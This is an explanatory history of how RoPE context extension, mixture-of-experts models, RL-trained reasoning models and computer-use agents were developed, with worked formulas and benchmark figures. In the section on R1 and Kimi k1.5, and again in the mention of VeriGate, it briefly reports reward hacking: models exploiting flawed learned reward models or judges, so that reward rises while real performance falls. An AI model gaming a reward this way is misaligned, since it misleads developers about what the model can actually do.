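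The method has a weakness in the middle pairs, some of which did not complete a circle in training and now slow down by less than a factor of s, so they still reach unfamiliar angles on long texts. According to EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, changing the base works better than linear interpolation without fine-tuning but worse with it. In practice the base also has to be higher than the formula gives. In rough tests on 13-billion-parameter models, described in *Implement customizable RoPE*, the programmer jxy found that tripling the window took a base of 57,200, compared with 30,500 from the formula.

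Emozilla soon proposed a further refinement, dynamic scaling, which adjusts s to the length of the text so far. If l is that length,

s = max(1, l/L).

With an original window of 2,048 tokens, a text of 1,500 tokens gets s = 1 and keeps its original positions, so scaling does not degrade it. A text of 4,096 tokens gets s = 2. Researchers were still developing this approach three years later, in methods such as *Jet-Long* (July 2026).

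Jxy proposed adding both the linear factor and the base as settings in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Its maintainer, Georgi Gerganov, at first preferred to wait, because new techniques were "popping up by the hour". He accepted the change on 15 July, 18 days after kaiokendev had learned of Meta's paper. By then, users had discussed the change of base, dynamic scaling and a correction to bloc97's method in the proposal's thread.

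### YaRN and Code Llama

The YaRN paper, which came out on 31 August, turned this series of posts into a single method. Its first two authors, Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, used the names bloc and emozilla in their contact addresses. They built on the correction to bloc97's method, known as "NTK-by-parts", which treats each pair according to r, the number of circles it completes within the original window. For LLaMA, they slowed pairs with r below 1 by the full factor s and left pairs with r above 32 alone. In between, they used a mixture:

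θ′ = (1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ, where γ = (r − 1)/31.

In LLaMA's original window of 2,048 tokens, the fastest pair completes 326 circles and the slowest completes 0.04 of one. YaRN keeps the fastest pair's speed and slows the slowest pair by the full factor s. It also multiplies the attention scores by a number above 1, about 1.6 when s is 16, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens.

Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2, Meta's next model, from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 with a total of 600 steps of fine-tuning on texts of at most 64,000 tokens. They also compared the methods on the first LLaMA, after fine-tuning it for windows 16 times the original length. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25, the original model scored 35.7, linear interpolation 25.9, the simple change of base 27.7, NTK-by-parts 32.7 and YaRN 30.0. Peng and colleagues wrote that YaRN had "no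 downsides" as a replacement for linear interpolation. That is fair on this comparison, but YaRN still made the model noticeably worse at short texts than the original.

Companies adopted the hobbyists' work quickly. Peng and colleagues report that Qwen 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, already used dynamic scaling with a changed base. Meta raised the base from 10,000 to 1 million in Code Llama, a family of programming models released shortly before YaRN, and called the change "adjusted base frequency". Peng and colleagues classify this as bloc97's method.

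It is unclear whether the Code Llama team found the idea independently or took it from bloc97, whose post had been public for more than a month. Code Llama used a base of one million, but bloc97's formula would suggest only about 260,000 for the window of about 100,000 tokens that Peng and colleagues give for the model. The team appears to have chosen the base by experiment, but this is weak evidence of independent discovery because someone using bloc97's formula would also have had to experiment. The new name is equally weak evidence, since companies often rename techniques. Independent discovery is therefore well supported for linear interpolation, while the change of base has one known discoverer and possibly a second.

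### Why rediscovery took days

Open weights were essential because rescaling positions requires changing the code that runs the model. Customers of a closed model such as GPT-3 could try new prompts but couldn't change that code. With LLaMA, people could edit a line, feed in a long text and see at once whether the output turned to gibberish.

More careful tests also took little compute. In the llama.cpp discussion, a user called FNsi tried about ten bases on a 13-billion-parameter model with a 16,000-token window. Perplexity was 6.77 at a base of 57,200 and 5.35 at 70,000, then rose to 5.80 at 120,000. The test used only a small amount of text, but it let one person find a good setting without any training.

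Everyone who ran LLaMA also faced the same 2,048-token limit. OpenAI's longer context windows showed that the limit wasn't fundamental but didn't reveal how to extend it. Many people were therefore looking for a solution, which required only one line of code.

Open weights alone can't explain the timing, because rotary embeddings had been public since 2021 and GPT-NeoX, an open model that used them, had been available since 2022. The most likely difference in 2023 was the number of people using LLaMA and running into its context limit. Closed developers may also have found linear interpolation earlier without publishing it, in which case June 2023 is only when the public learned of it. But by then Meta had nothing to gain from secrecy, because kaiokendev had already published the method.

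## Mixture-of-experts models, 1991 to 2026

Between December 2023 and March 2024, four developers introduced language models with the same unusual structure, called a mixture of experts. Mistral, a French company, released Mixtral. DeepSeek published DeepSeekMoE, Google announced Gemini 1.5, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok-1. Google researchers had published the method in January 2017, and the basic idea dates from 1991, so the close release dates are not evidence of simultaneous discovery.

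### How the experts share the work

In each layer of a transformer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

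A small trained component called the router chooses them. It multiplies the token's vector x by a table of weights, which produces a score hᵢ for each expert i. It keeps the K highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ),

where the sum covers only the chosen experts. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those experts produce:

y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x).

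If K is 2 and four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the first two process the token, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do nothing.

A mixture-of-experts model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, those that process a given token, determine how much arithmetic it does. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses two of eight experts in every layer and has 47 billion total parameters but 13 billion active ones. In the formula for training compute, C = 6 × N × D, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, pretrained on 17 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 400 billion parameters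 would have needed 31 times as many operations for the same number of tokens.

The main difficulty is keeping all the experts busy. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that a router tends to settle on the same few experts. These get more training and improve, so the router chooses them even more often. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, countered this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

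α × N × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ.

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ the average probability that the router gives it, and α a constant that Fedus and colleagues set at 0.01. With four experts and an even split, N × Σ fᵢ × Pᵢ is 1. If one expert has 70 per cent of both the tokens and the probability, and the others have 10 per cent each, the value rises to 2.08, so training pushes the router back towards an even split. Balance also affects speed, because the experts usually sit on different chips and an overloaded chip delays the others. Fedus and colleagues therefore capped the number of tokens per expert and let the surplus, typically less than 1 per cent of tokens, skip the layer.

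### From vowel sounds to a trillion parameters

In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several simple networks to divide up the task of telling vowels apart. The mixture was the whole model in that paper, but in 2013 another group placed mixtures inside a deeper network and hinted that most of the experts could stay switched off for any given input. Shazeer and colleagues at Google built explicitly on both papers. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the Google group, had also co-written the 1991 paper.

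The Google team put a layer of up to thousands of experts between two LSTM layers. On a standard collection of news text, a model with 4,096 experts had 24 per cent lower perplexity than models that did the same amount of arithmetic without the extra experts. Its perplexity of 34.1 was also slightly better than the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, 34.7, and it used 6 per cent of the computation.

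Google then moved the layer into the transformer. The system in *GShard* (2020) translated from 100 languages into English and sent each token to two experts. Shazeer's team had conjectured in 2017 that a router could learn only if it had at least two experts to compare. Fedus and colleagues, Shazeer among them, showed that one was enough. Their largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts, and it reached a given accuracy four times as fast as a dense Google model on the same computing budget. But total parameters are a poor guide to how good such a model is. A version with only 395 billion parameters scored higher on the SQuAD reading test, 89.6 against 87.7, because it did several times as much arithmetic per token.

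Other developers had taken up the method by 2021. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, published alternative ways to assign tokens to experts, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. Microsoft wrote software for training such models. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites Facebook's BASE layers and Microsoft's Tutel alongside the 1991 paper. Yet the best-known language models of the time, including GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA, were dense.

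### The reports about GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its architecture. On 20 June George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, claimed in an interview with Latent Space that it was a mixture of eight experts with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch who worked at Meta, replied that he "might have heard the same". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, a Microsoft executive had hinted at it the day before.

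Three weeks later, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). The details soon leaked from behind its paywall. According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had 16 experts with about 111 billion parameters each and used two at a time.

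The two accounts differ on the number of experts, but both give a total of nearly 1.8 trillion parameters. Two of the smaller experts add up to 222 billion parameters, so Hotz's figure may be a garbled version of the same information. The matching totals are therefore weak confirmation, since both accounts could come from one source. OpenAI had not commented when The Decoder published its article.

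True or not, the claim had reached other companies well before June. Chintala wrote that people passed such information around but that nobody wanted to say it out loud. In January 2023, before GPT-4 was released, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) had promised subscribers an account of how GPT-4 would get past the limits of dense models. If the claim was accurate, this was a leak, but only of the general principle. That principle had been in print for six years, so what rivals would have learned was that OpenAI had used it in its best model.

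### Four releases in four months

| Model | Public release | Experts per token | Link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | December 2023 | 2 of 8 | Its developers call the layer similar to GShard's |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | January 2024 | 2 permanent, plus 6 of 64 | Presented as an improvement on GShard |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | Not disclosed | Google had developed the method itself |
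| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 2 of 8 | Code but no paper |

The line of descent is plain for the first three. Jiang and colleagues listed only two differences between Mixtral's layer and GShard's: Mixtral has experts in every layer rather than every other one, and its rule for the second expert is simpler. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024), which adapted Mixtral to Chinese, says that Mistral trained Mixtral with a balancing penalty like that of Fedus and colleagues. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) of the Alan Turing Institute trace a path from GShard through Mixtral to DeepSeek's later V3, and conclude that V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough".

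Grok-1 has the same layout as Mixtral, with two of eight experts active for each token. But xAI said that pretraining ended in October 2023, two months before Mixtral came out, so xAI can't have copied Mistral's release. More likely, both companies started from the same Google papers, and eight experts is a convenient number when a server holds eight graphics processors.

These were four adoptions of one discovery, although anyone who judged only by dates, or only by whether rival products shared a design, would mistake them for independent discoveries.

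### Many small experts

DeepSeek did change the design. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued that when a model has only 8 or 16 experts, each one has to cover a jumble of unrelated knowledge. Their remedy was to cut every expert into smaller ones and use more of them at a time. With 16 experts and two chosen, the number of possible combinations is

16 × 15 / 2 = 120.

Splitting each of 16 experts into four gives 64 small experts, and using eight of them takes the same amount of computation as using two large ones. The number of possible combinations rises to 4,426,165,368.

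They also had some experts process every token. These experts can store knowledge useful for all tokens, such as basic grammar, so the other experts don't each have to learn it.

Dai and colleagues tested the design by training models with 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, was 2.060 for a small dense model, 1.867 for a GShard-style mixture and 1.808 for DeepSeekMoE. GShard's design needed experts one and a half times as large to match DeepSeekMoE. A model that ran all its experts on every token, using almost six times the computation, had a loss of 1.806, barely lower. The gain is real, at least for small models, but modest for a 37-million-fold increase in possible combinations of experts. Presumably, most of those combinations are never used or do much the same thing as others.

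The larger version, with 16.4 billion parameters, matched DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter dense model on most tests using about 40 per cent of the computation. It did worse on multiple-choice exams, scoring 45.0 per cent on MMLU against the dense model's 48.2.

Mixtral's experts seem to divide text more by form than by subject. Jiang and colleagues found no obvious pattern by topic. Biology abstracts and philosophy papers went to the experts in nearly the same proportions, while indentation in computer code always went to the same ones, especially in the first and last layers. This is a less neat division than the one Mercer and colleagues describe, in which the experts are specialised models, one for mathematics, one for coding and so on.

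### Why adoption took nearly seven years

Early on, hardware was a serious obstacle. Graphics processors are efficient when they apply the same weights to many tokens at once, but splitting tokens among experts leaves each expert with a small batch. If 1,024 tokens each go to 4 of 256 experts, an expert receives 16 on average. Tokens also have to travel between chips. Shazeer and colleagues enlarged these batches by pooling tokens from many machines, which took engineering that few groups could match. By late 2023, Mistral could direct users to MegaBlocks, published software that handles uneven loads efficiently.

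Training was also unreliable. When Fedus and colleagues used fast 16-bit arithmetic throughout, one of their models failed to train. Doing only the router's calculations in 32 bits fixed this without reducing speed, but the 395-billion-parameter version was still sometimes unstable. They also wrote that few people used such models partly because dense ones kept improving as developers made them larger, which left little motivation to try anything else.

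That changed when companies had to serve large models to the public. A dense model must read all its parameters from memory to generate each token. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model reads 2 terabytes per token, or about 67 terabytes a second at a fast reader's pace of about 33 tokens a second. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best available in 2023, can read about 27 terabytes a second in total. Patel and Wong argued that this limit, more than the cost of training, pushed OpenAI towards a mixture of experts. Such a model reads fewer parameters per token, but the operator still needs enough memory for every expert.

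Serving costs explain the timing best, because chatbots with huge audiences were new, while the hardware and stability problems had eased gradually since 2021. The GPT-4 rumour may have led some companies to adopt the method sooner, because it was evidence that the method worked in a leading commercial product. Hotz's interview came six months before Mixtral, which is long enough to train a model of that size. But Google didn't need the rumour, and the others could read about a working trillion-parameter model in a 2021 Google paper. Without records of when each company made its choice, one can't say how much the rumour contributed.

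Later adopters had even less left to discover. ByteDance used mixture-of-experts in Doubao-1.5-pro in January 2025, Meta in Llama 4 that April, and OpenAI in the open-weights models it released in August. OpenAI's release proved that the company used the method by then, but not that GPT-4 had used it. In February 2026 Arcee, a small American company, reported training three such models with no sudden jumps in the loss. The largest, Trinity Large, uses only 3 per cent of its parameters for each token, compared with 28 per cent for Mixtral.

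### Which parts could be independent

The core method spread through published work. Refinements are better candidates for independent discovery, because everyone who trains a router runs into the same few problems. The permanent experts are one possible case. Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek credited the prototype to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and others at Microsoft. The Microsoft group had introduced it for engineering reasons, whereas DeepSeek wanted to stop experts from duplicating knowledge. DeepSeek may have reached the idea alone and found the earlier paper afterwards, or read the paper first and seen another use for it. The different motives fit both explanations equally well, and Dai and colleagues don't say which happened.

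Methods for load balancing have varied more. The group that put mixtures inside a deep network in 2013 placed a hard limit on the router early in training, Shazeer's team used a penalty, and DeepSeek added a second penalty to even out the load between chips. Arcee introduced another method, Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates, for Trinity Large. With so many teams working on one narrow problem, some have probably found the same fix independently, but a developer may also give a new name to a fix it borrowed and adjusted.

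## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2026

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. It had learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Within six months DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google, Moonshot AI and Anthropic had released reasoning models too. Most of the ingredients had been published before o1, but nobody had published a system that worked nearly as well.

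### The published ingredients

Chain-of-thought prompting made models write out steps without making them any better at it. *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, improved a model by training it on its own successful reasoning:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes step-by-step solutions to many problems.
2. The researchers keep the solutions that reach the right answer.
3. For each problem it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads there.
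4. The researchers fine-tune the model on both sets of solutions and repeat the process.

The method works only if the starting model already does better than chance. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could not begin to improve even on arithmetic. The method also works poorly on yes-or-no questions, because a guess is right half the time, so bad reasoning often passes the filter.

Developers also had to decide whether to reward only the final answer (an outcome reward) or the individual steps (a process reward). Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They found that outcome feedback needed fewer labels to produce correct final answers, but that getting models to reason in sound steps required process feedback or an approximation of it. They generally favoured outcome feedback for tasks that can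 be checked reliably and completely.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) argued for judging each step of a solution and trained a second network, called a process reward model, to score the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits it with first showing that this kind of checking improves mathematical reasoning. Human experts had labelled the steps, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes as costly, slow and hard to scale. A later method, Math-Shepherd, avoided human labels by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75.

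*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek later used for R1. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent, a useful but incremental gain.

The remaining component was test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question after training. A month before o1 came out, Snell, Lee and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a study of how best to use it. They found that adjusting the method to the difficulty of the question was over four times as efficient as the usual method of sampling many answers and picking the best. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra test-time compute could help it outperform a model 14 times larger.

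### Learning from checkable answers

The fullest account of the training is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, and then built the more polished R1. Each step of R1-Zero's training worked as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions with known answers and an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
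2. It wrote 16 different solutions to each question.
3. A program checked every final answer, by comparing it with the correct one or by running the model's code on test cases. A correct maths answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and there was a separate reward for following the format.
4. GRPO compared each solution with the others for the same question.
5. Training made the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less probable.

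The comparison in the fourth step produces a number called the advantage. If the solutions in a group earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, solution i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose that 2 of 8 solutions are correct and set the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Rare successes count for more. A single correct solution out of 16 has an advantage of +3.87. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the question.

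Training then tries to increase, for each solution,

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × KL.

Here ρᵢ is the solution's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a good solution's probability brings no further gain once the ratio reaches 1 + ε. KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

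An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-written solution will turn out. GRPO replaces this prediction with the group average, which saves a lot of memory. But GRPO isn't essential, since PPO did almost as well in DeepSeek's own test after careful tuning.

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that contains a mistake and then corrects it gets the same reward as one that was right throughout. A model can therefore learn to check its work without any examples of checking. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps, while its solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

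DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began to write "wait" and reconsider. The word was almost absent early in training, and its use jumped after step 8,000. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of a solution at about step 8,200, and reports that accuracy and length both jumped then. The higher limit may therefore explain some of the change.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

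OpenAI said in its announcement of o1 that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively. The announcement included charts in which accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to think. On the AIME, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. OpenAI also published a few complete chains of thought, in which the model tries an approach, expresses doubt about it and switches to another.

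OpenAI withheld o1's algorithm, reward, training data and size. It showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. It did not disclose whether training had involved process rewards or a tree search like AlphaGo's. Someone who knew *Let's Verify Step by Step* could reasonably have guessed that o1 depended on step-by-step scoring, and spent months pursuing that approach.

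Rivals nonetheless learned that the approach worked, that it kept improving with scale, and roughly what the output looked like, which gave them much of the general principle.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weeks after o1-preview | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 2024 | 10 | A chatbot with visible reasoning |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 11 | Weights |
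| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 | 14 | A model with visible reasoning |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 19 | Weights and a paper on the method |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2025 | 19 | A paper on the method |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 24 | A model with visible reasoning |

DeepSeek's preview appeared to be better than o1-preview at mathematics, about equal at coding and worse at other tasks. The final training runs took less time than the ten weeks between OpenAI's announcement and DeepSeek's preview. R1-Zero's took 198 hours on 512 processors and R1's took about 80 hours. A team that already had a suitable algorithm and a good base model could have started after the announcement and finished by November. It could equally have started months earlier, so the interval doesn't establish when the work began.

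Google and Anthropic had at least as much computing power and talent as DeepSeek, but released their reasoning models later. They may have started later, or held working models back for testing.

### R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi k1.5 on 20 January 2025, so neither team could have taken its method from the other's paper. Both papers describe reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, without tree search or step-level rewards.

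| | R1 | *Kimi k1.5* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation before reinforcement learning | None for R1-Zero; thousands of edited R1-Zero solutions for R1 | A small set of long solutions, obtained by prompting |
| Inputs | Text | Text and images |
| Update rule | GRPO | A variant of mirror descent |
| Check on maths answers | Fixed rules | A trained model that reasons before it judges |
| Multiple-choice questions | 22,000 in science subjects | Excluded |
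| Penalty for long solutions | No | Yes, after an initial phase |
| AIME 2024 (o1 in the same paper) | 79.8% (79.2%) | 77.5% (74.4%) |
| MATH-500 (o1 in the same paper) | 97.3% (96.4%) | 96.2% (94.8%) |

The companies gave different figures for o1, but on these tests both of their models matched or slightly outscored it. R1 was clearly behind o1 on some other tests, including SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge on which R1 scored 30.1 per cent and o1 scored 47.0 per cent.

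DeepSeek and Moonshot left out similar components for different reasons. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit their flaws during long training. When it used one to reward helpfulness, the reward rose while the model's performance at competitive programming fell. Moonshot objected more to value functions, which estimate the prospects of an unfinished solution. Such a function would penalise a wrong step at once, but Moonshot thought a model learns from taking a wrong step and recovering. DeepSeek also thought these estimates were unreliable, because a model may later revise what it has written.

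Moonshot was more willing to use learned judges for final answers because a correct answer can take several forms, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2). In manual spot checks, a judge that reasoned first was right 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 84.4 per cent for a simpler one.

The two update rules have much in common, although they look quite different. Moonshot's rule, like GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward, but it does not divide by the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, Moonshot's rule gives the correct ones +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as GRPO's +1.73 and −0.58. The division mainly affects how much weight a very hard or very easy question gets compared with others. Since both rules worked, the choice of algorithm can't have been the main reason for their success.

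Moonshot chose its questions more carefully. It removed any that the model could guess within eight tries without reasoning, which deals with the weakness that *STaR* had found. Eight random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Moonshot also drew questions in proportion to how often the model failed them, so one with a 20 per cent success rate came up eight times as often as one with a 90 per cent rate.

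Moonshot's length penalty adjusted the reward for a correct solution by an amount ranging from +0.5 for the shortest in its group to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong solutions could have their reward reduced for length but never raised. Moonshot introduced the penalty only after an initial phase of training, because it could slow early learning.

The teams probably did find the same fix separately in one case. Programming-contest websites often keep their test cases private, so neither team had enough to check its model's code. Both generated tests with help from one of their own language models, then validated the tests against solutions that people had submitted. Moonshot kept a test if at least seven of ten submissions agreed on the result. DeepSeek used correct submissions to discard faulty tests and incorrect ones to pick tests that exposed errors. Any team training on contest problems would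 run into this shortage, and the solution is fairly obvious.

R1's longer recipe mostly made the model more pleasant to use, since the simpler R1-Zero already had nearly all of the mathematical ability. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek selected thousands of its correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. It then ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and ran reinforcement learning a second time. After the first fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0 per cent on AIME, below R1-Zero's 77.9, and the later stages raised the score to 79.8. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the score rose from R1-Zero's 24.7 to 87.6.

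### The two teams' paths

R1 built on DeepSeek's own earlier published research. At least eight of R1's 18 core contributors had worked on DeepSeekMath, including Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. The R1 paper credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that outcome rewards alone lead to long chains of thought. Wang was also first author of Math-Shepherd, which used step-level rewards, so the team had worked directly on such rewards before giving them up.

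Moonshot's paper gives a different rationale, starting from tree search, in which a program builds many partial solutions and a critic comments on each. The Kimi team observed that the partial solutions and comments are all text, so a model could write them one after another in a single long passage and learn to conduct the search itself. This made long contexts central, and the team trained with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. To save computation, it stored unfinished solutions and continued them in the next round of training.

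The Kimi and DeepSeek projects were probably independent of each other, but OpenAI influenced both. The Kimi paper cites o1 when it proposes training chains of thought by reinforcement learning, and adds that "prior published work has not produced competitive results". DeepSeek depended on o1 less, because it had its algorithm seven months before OpenAI's announcement. But the algorithm had produced a gain of only five points on MATH, which gave DeepSeek little reason to expect a result like R1-Zero. OpenAI's charts gave every developer a reason to train for longer. Whether R1 also drew on OpenAI's outputs is a separate question.

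### How hard the method was to find

Buck and Anders write that OpenAI was at first quite secretive about reinforcement learning with chains of thought, but that, from what Buck has heard, the company wrongly assumed others already knew about the method. If so, capable rivals had overlooked it for some time even though most of its ingredients were public, which would be evidence against a very high rediscovery rate before September 2024. But the remark is second-hand, and "knew about" could mean anything from having heard of the idea to having a working model.

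Some researchers object that the discovery was smaller than DeepSeek's account suggests. They argue that base models already check and correct themselves before any reinforcement learning, and that training makes them do so more often. DeepSeek's own data partly support this view. Use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training, so the model was using some of them from the start. The R1 paper also acknowledges that the base model's pretraining text included a large amount of written reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

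If the objection is right, rediscovery should be easy for anyone with a strong base model. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem 15.6 per cent of the time, R1-Zero's starting average on the AIME. Sixteen attempts then include at least one success with a probability of

1 − 0.844¹⁶ ≈ 93 per cent,

so there is nearly always something to reinforce. With a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the probability is only 1.6 per cent. This also helps to explain the timing. GPT-2 was too weak for *STaR* to work, and by 2024 several developers had models that were strong enough, which is the kind of shared precondition that Merton had in mind.

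The final stages were also cheap. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. This excludes the much more expensive pretraining of the base model and, apparently, the failed experiments. Although the method was cheap to repeat, it may still have been hard to find, because before R1 a developer could not be sure that process rewards and search were unnecessary, and testing each alternative at scale would have taken time and money.

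Since January 2025, any developer has been able to read two published papers with complete recipes for training reasoning models, so later models are weak evidence of independent discovery. In June 2026, for example, Microsoft AI (2026) described MAI-Thinking-1 as trained from scratch "without distillation from third-party models". If that is accurate, Microsoft didn't train it on the outputs of other developers' models, but its researchers could still have learned the method from the papers.

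Researchers have returned to step-level rewards for tasks that a simple rule can't check. *PRO-Step* applies them to answers that rely on retrieved documents, where each step must be logical and supported by those documents. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to get high scores from a flawed judge without reasoning any better, a problem DeepSeek had also encountered.

### Olympiad gold, July 2025

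Proofs are another task without a simple check, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot had left them out of their training questions. But in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced two days apart that they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that requires full written proofs. Each company's model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold.

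Both models worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language for those systems, and the systems then took up to three days to solve some of them.

OpenAI used an experimental general-purpose reasoning model and credited new work in reinforcement learning and test-time compute. It published the model's proofs, which three former medallists graded, but did not describe its method. Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. It said it had used new reinforcement learning techniques with theorem-proving data, given the model access to a collection of good solutions, and added general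 hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. The contest's official graders marked its proofs.

Neither company explained how it had rewarded proofs during training, which is probably where most of the novelty was. "Reinforcement learning and more test-time compute" describes almost every reasoning model since o1, so the two methods could be nearly identical or have little in common. The closeness of the announcements doesn't show that the companies reached this standard at the same time, because both had to wait for the same problems to be released in mid-July. Either could have had a model that good weeks or months earlier.

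## Computer-use and deep-research agents, 2024 to 2025

Between October 2024 and February 2025, at least six developers launched agents (systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to finish a task). Some operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, while others did research on the web and wrote reports.

Anthropic was the first of the six to offer computer use, announcing a public beta on 22 October 2024 in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*. Google announced Project Mariner, an agent for web browsers, on 11 December, according to Silicon Republic. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, published UI-TARS in January 2025, and OpenAI released Operator on 23 January.

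The report-writing agents came just as close together. Google launched Deep Research on the day it announced Mariner, and OpenAI launched a product of the same name on 2 February 2025. The search company Perplexity and xAI released their own versions later that month.

### How the agents work

A computer-use agent repeats a short loop:

1. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction.
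2. The model works out the next action, such as a click at a particular point or a line of typing.
3. The program carries out the action on the computer.
4. It takes a new screenshot, and the loop continues until the model judges that it has finished or needs the user.

Anthropic's version required customers to supply the computer, as Willison (2024) explained on the day of release in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*. The model places a click by counting pixels across and down from the edge of a screenshot. In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic describes accurate counting as critical and acknowledges that the model, which sees only a series of screenshots, can miss a notification that appears briefly between them.

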